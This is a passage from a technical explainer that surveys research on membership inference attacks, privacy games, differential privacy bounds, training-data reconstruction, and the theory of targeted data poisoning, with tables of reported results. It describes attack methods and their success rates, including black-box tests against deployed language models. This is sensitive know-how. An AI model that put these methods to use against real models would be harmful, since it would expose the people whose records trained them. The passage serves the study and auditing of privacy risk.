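- Near the minimum, the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is constant.
- Training has reached a stationary state, in which the weights still jitter but no longer drift.
- Removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the loss at the minimum.
- Each record's loss is close to the average, and the loss at the minimum isn't zero. The formula for the batch noise needs both.

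Suri and colleagues expect the third assumption to hold when the dataset is large enough and z is not an outlier. But outliers are among the records most exposed to membership inference, as Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*. The last assumption is a problem for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, since the formula predicts no jitter when the loss at the minimum is zero.

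The theorem also covers only part of r. It compares jitter around two neighbouring minima and assumes that training ended up in that neighbourhood. In a real network, the initial weights and early batches help determine where training ends up.

### Testing the Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned the score into a test, the Inverse Hessian Attack. The attacker needs the weights, the learning rate and other training settings, and every training record except the one being tested, but doesn't have to train any other models.

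They compared it with LiRA, a strong black-box test that trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compares the target model's loss on the record with theirs. For each dataset, they trained 128 models, each on a random half of the data, so the results average over both the data and r. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and the percentage is the share of members caught when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

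| Data and model | Loss threshold | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records), 32 hidden units | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.644, 4.7% | 0.703, 13.7% |
| MNIST digits, odd or even, logistic regression | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.568, 2.8% | 0.542, 2.6% |
| FashionMNIST clothing pictures, 6 hidden units | 0.507, 1.0% | 0.578, 3.0% | 0.594, 4.1% |

The white-box test did clearly better on the shopping records. On FashionMNIST, the difference in AUC was within the reported uncertainty of about 0.02. The white-box test did worse on the odd-or-even task, which is surprising because Suri and colleagues chose squared-error loss for that task to match their assumption of a quadratic loss.

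The white-box test's advantage on shopping records could come from its access to the other training records rather than from the weights. To check, Suri and colleagues gave black-box tests the same access on a smaller version of the shopping dataset. One black-box test trained 100 reference models per record on all the other records and reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the white-box test. The researchers concluded that the gain came mainly from the weights.

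That conclusion is too strong. Ordinary LiRA, which doesn't use the other records, scored 0.767 in the same comparison. An informed black-box attacker, who knows the other records, could ignore them and run LiRA. The best test available to that attacker therefore scores at least 0.767, and access to the weights adds at most 0.024. On a sample of 500 members and 500 non-members, the informed black-box test caught 23.4% of members and the white-box test caught 23.0%, with about 5% of non-members wrongly flagged.

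The white-box test compares much better with ordinary LiRA when false alarms must be very rare. With 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged, it identified 19% of members on the smaller dataset, against 2.8% for LiRA. When the tests flagged about 30% of non-members, they agreed on only 44% of members, so an auditor could learn something from running both.

The test depends heavily on knowing nearly all the training data. When Suri and colleagues hid a random 10% of the other records, the share of members the test caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 19% to 4%. With 80% hidden, the test was almost useless. This follows from the reading of I₂, because the hidden records' gradients are much larger than the small remainder that z would explain.

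Model size is the other limit, because the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. The network with 32 hidden units has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. A model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. An approximation avoids storing the matrix and loses almost no accuracy, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small network.

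Even on a four-layer network trained on the shopping records, the white-box test did worse than LiRA, with an AUC of 0.691 against 0.843. A larger network's loss is almost flat in many directions, so inverting the Hessian requires damping, which means adding a constant to its curvatures. More damping raised the AUC to 0.768, but Suri and colleagues don't know how to choose the right amount before seeing the results.

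### What each theorem proves

Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that if training draws a model's parameters with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), an attacker who can measure losses learns nothing more about the training records from the weights. The theorem doesn't cover training that follows another distribution, but the abstract's phrase "black-box attacks are as good as white-box attacks" is easy to read as a claim about neural networks in general.

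Suri and colleagues showed that this conclusion fails under a more realistic model of training, where the loss on z is no longer enough. They describe this as a proof that optimal membership inference requires the weights, but their theorem doesn't rule out getting the missing information through queries. In the two-weight example, querying a record whose loss depended only on a would immediately distinguish the two models. They acknowledge that they don't know how much worse the best black-box test is than the best white-box test.

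### Using weights without knowing the initial ones

Cretu and colleagues write a trained model as the output of a training algorithm that takes a dataset and a seed, much like the formula h = train(H, X, Y, r). They found that white-box tests often perform worse than expected partly because the attacker trains substitute models with a different seed from the target's. The substitutes learn similar features to the target but store them in different units. A detector trained to use the feature at unit 7 in the substitutes will therefore get a different feature from unit 7 in the target.

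They measured this on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, using the signals in its second-to-last layer.

| How the attacker trained the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| On the target itself, with some members already known | 0.805 |
| On substitutes with the target's initial weights | 0.750 |
| On substitutes with other initial weights | 0.509 |
| On the same substitutes, after reordering their units to match the target's | 0.813 |

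Of the sources of randomness in r, the initial weights had the largest effect. Changing only the initial weights put the first layer's trained weights about as far from the target's as randomly shuffling that layer's units did. Changing the data order, the dropout choices or the whole training set moved the trained weights less than half as far. Black-box tests avoid this problem because the output for "cat" is in the same position in every network.

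If an attacker trains substitute models from the same public model the target was fine-tuned from, the substitutes' weights should therefore mostly align with the target's without reordering.

Cretu and colleagues' results are evidence that a model's weights can help reveal its training records. A detector that combined outputs, gradients and internal signals had an AUC of 0.860, against 0.816 for one that used outputs alone. But the target network was badly overfitted, with 99.9% accuracy on its training data and 67.5% on new pictures. Both detectors were also trained only on the target, so the outputs-only detector couldn't compare a record's loss with its typical loss under other models, as LiRA does.

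### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

White-box tests have beaten black-box ones on larger image models, but only under particular conditions. The clearest case is a test from Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*. It uses a theoretical result about certain networks that gradient descent trains until they classify all their training data correctly. If training continues for long enough, the weights end up pointing in the same direction as a weighted sum of gradients from the training records:

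θ = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, and no cᵢ is negative. The attacker computes gradients for a pool of candidate records, finds the coefficients that best reproduce the weights, and flags the records with large coefficients. The equation should hold for whatever weights training produces, so the attacker doesn't need r or any substitute models.

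Golbari and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the small ten-class images of CINIC-10. They removed three things that reference-model tests normally rely on, first separately and then together. The table shows the share of members caught when 0.01% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

| What the attacker doesn't have | LiRA | White-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7.6% | 3.7% |
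| The training settings, such as the learning rate | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Non-members from the same source as the training data | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| The share of candidates that are members | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| All three | 2.3% | 5.3% |

At this false-alarm rate, the white-box test won only when all three were missing. It also won then on two other datasets and two other architectures, including the larger ResNet-50. So the weights can make up for not knowing "train" and the data source, but an attacker who knows both does better with LiRA. The white-box attacker also needs a pool of candidates that contains much of the training set. With only 10% of the training set in the pool, Golbari and colleagues describe their test as competitive rather than superior.

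Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) independently evaluated the Inverse Hessian Attack, a white-box test, in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, with mixed results. They trained only the final layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, which keeps the Hessian small. On CIFAR-100 with eight images per class, LiRA identified 97% of members and the Inverse Hessian Attack identified 43%, with each wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. LiRA also outperformed the Inverse Hessian Attack on CIFAR-10 at every dataset size they tried.

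On PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images, the white-box test overtook LiRA once the training set was large. With 16,384 images per class, the white-box test identified 5% of members, while LiRA identified 1%, no better than guessing. The 5% figure varied a lot between repeats, and the attacker again knew every other training record, so Bai and colleagues can't attribute the gain to the weights alone.

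Using a Hessian that takes less compute may not reduce accuracy much. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) approximates the distribution of a network's weights using the Hessian. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with only the diagonal entries worked about as well as a more detailed one.

For language models, researchers mostly read internal signals instead of computing Hessians. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, a test that uses a model's hidden states and its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. *AttenMIA* (2026) also uses attention and reports much better results than tests based on output confidence.

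Tests that use only a model's text output have improved as well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) has the model continue a passage and measures how much of the original wording the continuation reproduces. This test performed nearly as well as tests that the paper classes as white-box, and sometimes better. An apparent advantage from reading the weights can therefore disappear when black-box tests improve.

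In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku without access to their weights. They estimated word probabilities from the models' generated text and identified 42% of training records on average, while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Only the developers, or an auditor with access to the weights, could measure how much more a white-box test would catch on those models.

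## Privacy attacks scored with the data or the seed held fixed

Suri and colleagues scored their membership tests by averaging over many trained models. That average describes a training procedure, but a hospital that has trained one model on one set of patients needs to know how exposed those particular patients are. For some of them, the exposure is very different from the average.

### Membership inference as a game

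Researchers can state exactly what an attack's score means by defining the attack as a game, an idea they took from cryptography. A challenger runs the training function, and an attacker tries to guess something about its inputs. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, start from a game whose rounds go like this:

1. The challenger draws a dataset from a population of records and trains a model h on it with fresh training randomness r.
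2. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record z from the dataset or draw one from the population.
3. The attacker receives h and z and guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker knows the population and the training procedure. In the black-box version, the attacker can only query h. Over many rounds, the attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1

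which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

Small details of the game can greatly affect an attacker's score. Salem and colleagues give an example in which half of all draws from the population produce the same record, x₀. Suppose the challenger only uses non-members that are absent from the dataset. Then x₀, which is almost certainly in the dataset, almost never comes up as a non-member, but it accounts for about half of the members. An attacker who answers "member" whenever z is x₀ and "non-member" otherwise is right about 75% of the time without looking at the model.

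The score's meaning also depends on what the challenger redraws between rounds. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) distinguish four games in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*.

| Game | Data X, Y | Record z | Randomness r | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | redrawn | redrawn | redrawn | The training procedure |
| Fixed model | fixed | redrawn | fixed | One released model, averaged over records |
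| Fixed record | redrawn | fixed | redrawn | One person, averaged over datasets and r |
| Fixed record and dataset | fixed | fixed | redrawn | One person in one dataset, averaged over r |

In the two games with a fixed record z, the challenger trains one model with z and another without it, and a coin flip determines which one the attacker receives.

The one-weight model illustrates the game with a fixed record and dataset. Let A be the record and B the rest of the data. Half the time, the attacker can tell from the final weight whether A was in the training data. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, so the best possible attacker is right 75% of the time. If the challenger also fixed the seed r, the attack would give the same answer for the same model every time, and there would be no probability to measure.

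### A record that is safe on average

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients, one of whom is 97 years old. In 90% of the possible datasets, there are other patients of about that age, and an attack on this patient's record is right 52% of the time. In the other 10% there are none, so the model fits the record closely and the attack is right 95% of the time. The game that redraws the dataset averages these cases and gives a score of 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 95% = 56%, which greatly understates the patient's risk if the hospital's actual dataset has no one else of about that age.

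Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured how much these two scores differ. Their main experiment used Synthpop, a program that learns from real records to generate artificial ones, and Adult, a set of census records. They fixed one dataset of 1,000 records. To score a record on this dataset, they trained 1,000 models with different seeds, half on the full dataset and half with the record replaced by another. They then scored the same record with the same attack on models trained on freshly drawn datasets.

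For 15% of the records, the AUC on the fixed dataset and the averaged AUC differed by more than 0.1, and the largest difference was 0.26. Guépin and colleagues called a record high-risk if its AUC on the fixed dataset was above 0.8. For 94% of these records, the averaged AUC was 0.8 or lower, so an auditor relying on it would have missed them. The researchers repeated the comparison with another generator, another census and two classifiers.

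| Model and data | High-risk records missed | Typical error in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop, Adult | 94% | 0.07 |
| Baynet (another generator), Adult | 73% | 0.05 |
| Synthpop, UK census | 94% | 0.14 |
| Baynet, UK census | 67% | 0.04 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.07 |
| Small classifier, Adult | 100% | 0.05 |

The share of missed records overstates the problem somewhat. It includes records whose AUC falls only from 0.81 to 0.79 and leaves out records whose risk the average exaggerates. Chance explains little of the gap for Synthpop on Adult, because repeating the measurement changed an AUC by only about 0.01. CIFAR-10 had the lowest share, which Guépin and colleagues suspect is because its dataset was larger (10,000 images). In a larger dataset, an unusual record is more likely to stay unusual when the other records change.

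The averaged score is a valid measure of risk across datasets, but not of the risk on a particular dataset. For a plain success rate, it is exactly the mean of the risks on the individual datasets, as in the hospital example. Guépin and colleagues found that this was also approximately true of their AUCs. Their experiment doesn't isolate r completely, because the replacement record changed from one model to the next, but they found evidence that this had only a minor effect.

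Averaging can also hide how much an attacker gains from knowing the data. On the fixed dataset, an attacker who knew every other record but not whether z was included reached a mean AUC of 0.792, while one who had only similar data reached 0.601. When the challenger redrew the dataset, the mean AUCs were 0.636 and 0.600, respectively.

### Choosing what to compare a record with

Each game also leads to an attack. The attacker flags a record as a member if the target model's loss on it is below a threshold, and sets that threshold so that a chosen share of losses in a comparison group fall below it. Ye and colleagues tried five comparison groups on models trained on shopping records. The table shows the share of members caught when about 5% or 30% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

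| Losses used for comparison | 5% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other records, on other models | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| Other records, on the target model | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| The same record, on models trained on other data | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| The same record, on models trained to imitate the target | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| The same record, on models trained on the target's other records | 81.6% | 96.8% |

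The attacker labels new records with the target's outputs and trains models on them, hoping that these models resemble what the target would have been if trained without z. This helped the attack at the higher false-alarm rate but not at the lower one.

The attacker in the last row knows all the training data apart from z, so r is the only other unknown. In this experiment, not knowing r did little to stop the attacker from identifying members. But the informed black-box test that Suri and colleagues ran on shopping records caught only 23% of members at a similar false-alarm rate. Few real attackers know so much about the data, but an organisation auditing its own model does.

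### How LiRA uses retrained models

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran LiRA with 256 reference models. Each trains on a random half of a pool of records, arranged so that every record is in the training data of exactly 128 models. The attacker takes the probability p that a model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to

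φ = log(p/(1 − p))

This stretches out the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the resulting scores roughly follow a normal curve. The attacker fits one normal curve to the 128 scores from models trained with the record and another to the 128 scores from models trained without it, then computes how much more likely the target's score is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose the "with" curve has a mean of 3, the "without" curve has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the target gives the correct label a probability of 92.4%, its score is 2.5. That score is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, so a prior membership probability of 50% would rise to 73%, and one of 1% would rise to 2.7%. This ratio approximates the ratio in the optimal membership test, but uses a single output of the model instead of all its parameters.

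Because both the data and the training randomness r vary between reference models, the curves LiRA fits are wider than they would be if the data were fixed. LiRA is therefore best suited to the game with a fixed record and redrawn data, even though attackers use it on one released model.

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seeds and the random halves. In each repeat, they listed the records that LiRA flagged on at least one model, using a threshold meant to flag one non-member in 100,000. On average, two lists shared about half of their combined records. Of the 4,833 records that appeared on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) appeared on all 12.

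Ranking the records by risk gave steadier results, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between repeats. Of the records in the top 1% in one repeat but not in another, 70% were still in the top 3% in the other. The list from a single run is therefore unstable mostly near the cutoff, so an organisation looking for its most exposed records should use a looser cutoff or combine several runs.

LiRA was also much weaker against well-trained models. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it caught 10.3% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Standard measures against overfitting, such as dropout and stronger augmentation, reduced the share of members caught to 2.7%, and starting from a pretrained network as well reduced it to 0.5%.

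Even the remaining flags can be unreliable. Jebreel and colleagues considered an attacker who sets the strict threshold using only the reference models. One in ten candidates was a member. On average, 99% of flags were correct for ordinary networks, 91% for networks trained with measures against overfitting, and 71% for networks that used those measures and also started from a pretrained network.

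Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, conclude that these attacks are a weak threat to classifiers under realistic conditions. Among other criteria, they require at least 95% of the records an attack flags as members to be members when one candidate in ten is, and they discount attacks that take as much computing as training the target model. The computing criterion seems too strict for small models, since anyone with a graphics card can train dozens of them. Their argument also relies largely on scores averaged over many records, which can hide a few badly exposed ones.

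### Language models across 127 seeds

Pretraining a language model a hundred times takes so much compute that researchers had mostly tested language models with weaker attacks. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from the web. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models, and using 256 barely improved the attack.

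When models trained for a single pass on an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, and it was 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the text had a clearer effect. When a model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

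Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million parameters on the same set of about half a million texts, changing only the seed that set the order of the batches. They attacked every copy with one set of reference models. The AUC hardly changed between copies, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007, but the attack's answers for individual texts changed much more.

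To measure this, they used the flip rate, which is the probability that the attack gives different answers about the same text on two randomly chosen copies. If the attack flags a text on a share s of all the models that the seeds could produce,

flip rate = 2s(1 − s)

This rate is 0 when the answer never changes and 0.5 when the attack flags the text on exactly half of the models. Hayes and colleagues treated an answer as indistinguishable from a coin flip when the measured rate was at least about 0.487, meaning the attack flagged the text on 52 to 75 of the 127 models. Many texts fell in this range, and texts from the training data did so more often than others. As with jailbreaks, the overall score can be stable even when models disagree on many individual cases.

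They conclude that the attack provides no reliable knowledge about these texts. That is fair for their example, where the reference models' losses with and without the text overlap heavily. But a flag can be informative even when the flip rate is near 0.5. Suppose the attack flags a text on half of the models trained with it and on 1% of those trained without it. The answer will often change with the seed, yet a flag still multiplies the odds of membership by 50.

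An auditor who only wants a model's overall vulnerability score may not need reference models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) estimates LiRA's success from the target model's losses alone. The best predictor for image classifiers was the tail of the loss distribution. For language models of up to 1 billion parameters, it was the AUC of a simple loss-threshold attack. Neither estimate identifies which records are exposed.

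### Differential privacy as a bound over r

Tests like these apply only to the datasets and attacks that someone tried. Differential privacy gives a guarantee for all of them. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible models,

Pr_r[train(H, D, r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr_r[train(H, D′, r) ∈ S]

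Here D includes the inputs X and the labels Y. Only r is random, and the inequality must hold for every dataset, including the one with a single 97-year-old patient.

A limit on what the attacker can learn follows from Bayes' rule. Seeing the model can multiply the odds that z was in the data by at most e^ε, even for an attacker who knows all the other records. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by at most ε. The function that turns log-odds u back into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), never has a slope above 1/4, so

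P(in | h) ≤ prior + ε/4

With a prior of 50% and ε = 1, the simple bound is 75%, close to the exact limit of 73.1%. With a prior of 1% and the same ε, the simple bound is 26%, while the exact limit is 2.7%. At ε = 8 and a prior of 50%, the exact limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee has almost no practical value.

Many training methods satisfy a looser definition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Salem and colleagues give the tightest known bound on the attacker's advantage under that definition:

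advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0 this is 0.46, which again means being right 73.1% of the time. The bound applies to guesses about single records. Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from learning properties of the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it.

Randomness in training does not guarantee privacy. The one-weight model uses two random coin flips, but a final weight of 0.25 can occur only if A was in the data, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. The program could fix this by adding noise x to the final weight. For any outcome of the two flips, removing A changes the weight by at most 0.5. If x has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/0.5), a shift of 0.5 changes the density by at most a factor of e, which gives ε = 1 for this pair of datasets.

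The noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, almost as large as the gap between the lowest and highest possible weights, so it ruins the model. With thousands of records, each one usually has a smaller effect, so less noise can hide it. Engineers usually train real networks with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise at each step.

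### When the attacker knows the noise

The differential privacy guarantee holds only while the noise is secret. If r is fixed and there is no hardware nondeterminism, each dataset produces exactly one model. When two neighbouring datasets produce different models, each model has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, and no finite ε allows that. An attacker who knows r and the other records can train with and without z and check which result matches h. Hardware nondeterminism might make the match inexact after a long training run, but it gives no bound on ε.

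In the one-weight model, suppose the released weight is 0.61 and the attacker learns that the added noise was 0.36. The original weight was then 0.25, so A was certainly in the data. Over many rounds, an attacker who knows the noise but not the coin flips is right 75% of the time, the same as with no noise.

An attacker who also knows the coin flips is right 87.5% of the time. Three of the four equally likely draws reveal the record. In the fourth, the weight starts at 1 and A comes first, so the step on A changes nothing and the attacker has to guess.

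The initial weights are one part of r that can be public, because the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD holds for any initial weights. The guarantee comes from the noise added to the gradients and, in the usual calculation, from keeping the choice of batches secret. Publishing the seed undermines the guarantee if the program also uses the seed to generate the noise. A weak random number generator can also reveal the noise.

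### Reconstructing training records without the seed

In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a training record itself. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the trained weights and every training record except one. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, each with a known record in place of the missing one, and then trains another network, the reconstructor, to predict the missing record from a model's weights.

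On MNIST digits, the attack worked when the attacker knew the target's initial weights. When the attacker didn't know them and had to start each of their own models from new random weights, the attack failed at every learning rate tried. Balle and colleagues then tested the easier task of deciding whether a given digit was in the training data, and found this was also difficult without the initial weights. This matches what Cretu and colleagues found for white-box membership tests.

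Hiding the initial weights defeated this attack, but another attack may not need them. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) assumed that the attacker knows the trained weights, the training procedure, the number of training records and the population they come from, but not the seed or any of the training records. The targets were image classifiers that kept most of a pretrained network unchanged, with only one or two new layers trained on 10 to 40 pictures.

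Because these training runs are short, the attacker could train 2.56 million models, each with its own pictures and seed. From these models, the reconstructor learned to turn the weights of the new layers into a training picture. As in the attacks on Magika, the attacker dealt with an unknown r by sampling it many times.

A reconstruction counts as successful if it is close enough to one of the training pictures. This can happen by chance, so Maciazek and Allison also measured how often a reconstruction was equally close to a picture in an unrelated training set. Without this check, an attacker who always returned the same typical picture could appear successful. If that picture matched 5% of the population, it would match at least one of 40 training pictures 87% of the time. The table shows the success rate when "close enough" is defined so that only 1% of reconstructions match an unrelated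 training set.

| Pictures | 10 training pictures | 40 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The seed probably protected these networks so little because the new layers started from very small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.002 or less. When Maciazek and Allison used larger initial weights, the attack became less successful, but stopping it completely took weights so large that the classifier's accuracy fell sharply. The attacker also knew all the unchanged layers, so the features fed into the new layers were the same in every model.

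DP-SGD could stop the attack, but it greatly reduced accuracy. Maciazek and Allison considered a network protected when the success rate fell to 1.5%, with chance matches still at 1%. With 10 training pictures, this required an ε of about 7 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points on both. With 40 pictures, accuracy fell by slightly more than 10 points. Even at ε = 7, the formal limit on membership inference is 99.9% for a prior of 50%. The noise stopped this attack because the attacker knew much less than the one differential privacy is designed to withstand.

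## Data poisoning with the learner's random bits hidden or visible

In data poisoning, the attacker changes part of the training data X and the labels Y before the training function runs, whereas a privacy attacker studies the model after training. Some poisoning attackers want to make the model worse in general. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on one particular input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves that one application.

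A poisoning attacker must choose their changes to the training data before training, so it may matter whether they can see the training randomness r first. A secret seed gave Gmail's classifier little protection against altered files. Against poisoning, hidden randomness can help some learners a lot, but a 2025 theorem shows that a well-designed learner can do just as well without it.

### The poisoning game

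Learning theorists call the training procedure a learner and r its random bits. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the attack as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of labelled inputs.
2. A challenger draws n training examples and one test example from it at random.
3. The attacker sees all of these and replaces up to a share η of the training examples.
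4. The learner trains on the altered data and labels the test input.

The attacker wins if the label is wrong. With 10,000 training examples and η = 0.01, the attacker can replace 100 of them.

With private randomness, the learner's bits stay hidden while the attacker chooses the changes. With public randomness, the attacker sees r first. Let S be the clean data, S′ any dataset the attacker can make from it within the budget, and (x, y) the test example. The attacker's chance of winning is the average over S and (x, y) of

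private: max over S′ of Pr_r[h(x) ≠ y]

public: Pr_r[some S′ gives h(x) ≠ y]

With private randomness, the attacker must choose a single S′ that works for as many draws of r as possible, whereas with public randomness the attacker can choose a different S′ for each r. For any given learner, the attack is therefore at least as likely to succeed when the randomness is public.

The results compare the learner with the best rule in a fixed class, such as all the ways to split a plane with a straight line. The setting is realizable if some rule in the class labels the whole population correctly. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such rule, and the learner's excess error is its error minus the best rule's error.

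The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a cut-off rule on a line labels points above some value "yes" and points below it "no". These rules can give a single point either label, but none can label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher "no", so d = 1. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, d = 3.

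### Sampling and voting

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) formally defined the game. They mostly studied an attacker who can replace b examples, where b grows more slowly than n. They proved that, in the realizable setting, any class that is learnable without an attack is still learnable under this one, whether r is hidden or visible, although the two cases need different learners.

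If the learner's random bits r are hidden from the attacker, the learner can train on a random sample of √(n/b) of its n examples, where b is the number of examples the attacker can replace. With a million examples and b = 100, the learner uses only 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. An attacker who can see r knows which 100 examples the learner will use and can replace them all.

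If r is visible, the learner can split the data into √(bn) parts, train a separate model on each, and take a majority vote. In the same example, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, so the attacker's 100 replacements affect at most 100 parts, or 1% of the votes, even if the attacker sees r. But a majority vote of thousands of models is usually not itself a model in the class. For example, a vote among classifiers with straight boundaries can have a crooked boundary. If r is hidden, the learner can return a single model from the class.

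### When a perfect rule exists

Hanneke and colleagues showed that when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share η of the data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee in the realizable setting is of order dη.

Their learner also predicts by a vote among models. Suppose the attacker can replace 1,000 of a million examples, so that η = 0.001. The learner splits the data into 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each and trains a model on each part, so the attacker can affect at most a seventh of the models. The vote is safe unless at least a sixth of the models would have been wrong about the test input without the attack. Each model is wrong with probability at most 7ηd, so the chance that at least a sixth of them are wrong is at most six times that, or 42ηd, which is 12.6% when d = 3.

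This learner uses no random bits, and hidden ones wouldn't improve the rate. Suppose the population contains d − 1 rare inputs, each making up a share η/2. The training data then contain about ηn/2 copies of each, few enough for the attacker to relabel every copy of whichever one is the test input. The learner can only guess its label. The test input is rare with probability η(d − 1)/2, so every learner has an error of order dη on some population.

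An earlier result from Gao and colleagues seems much worse. They considered planes in space that separate positive points on one circle from negative points on another circle below it. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the poisoned data perfectly, and any learner that would find the right plane given enough clean data finds the tilted one instead. Even if the attacker controls a tiny fixed share of the data, the error on the target approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

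The voting learner avoids this because it trains each model on at most about 1/(7η) examples. This limit also means that, for some populations, its error on clean data does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

### Predicting a coin toss

Deterministic learners do much worse when no rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a class of only two rules, "always heads" and "always tails". The training data are coin tosses, and the learner has to predict one more toss, which the attacker has already seen.

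Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner predicts that a new target toss will match whichever side came up more often. Without an attack, it is wrong 50% of the time, like any other learner. If the target toss is heads, the attacker changes 100 heads in the training data to tails. The attack fails only if the data originally had more than 5,100 heads, which is two standard deviations above the average. Changing 1% of the tosses therefore raises the error from 50% to about 98%.

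An attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%, however clever its rule. If the learner predicts heads after seeing only tails, or tails after seeing only heads, the attacker chooses a coin that always lands on the side the learner saw, and the learner is always wrong. Otherwise, as the coin's probability of heads goes from 0 to 1, the learner's chance of predicting heads goes continuously from 0 to 1, so for some coin it is exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that, for this coin, the attacker can almost always get the wrong prediction by changing about √(n ln 2n) of the n tosses. That is 315 of 10,000 tosses, and the share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

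The coin is an extreme case, because even the best rule is wrong about half the time. Hanneke and colleagues also built a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη. This guarantee can still be useful when the best rule is almost always right.

A randomised learner can resist the attack even on the coin. For example, it could draw a threshold uniformly between 4,000 and 6,000 and predict heads if the number of heads is above it. If the target is heads, the attacker lowers the count from about 5,000 to about 4,900. The learner is then wrong if the threshold is 4,900 or more, which is true of 1,100 of the 2,000 possible values, so its error is about 55%.

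Seeing the threshold doesn't help the attacker. If the threshold is 4,900 or more, the same 100 changes work, and if it is lower, no 100 changes would be enough. Seeing the random choice does help against a learner that takes the majority of 100 randomly chosen tosses. The attacker can then change all 100 of them, whereas if the choice is hidden, the sample contains about one altered toss on average.

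| Learner | Error without attack | 100 changes, bits hidden | 100 changes, bits visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 10,000 tosses | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Majority of 100 random tosses | 50% | 58% | 100% |
| Random threshold from 4,000 to 6,000 | 50% | 55% | 55% |

### Why visible bits need not cost anything

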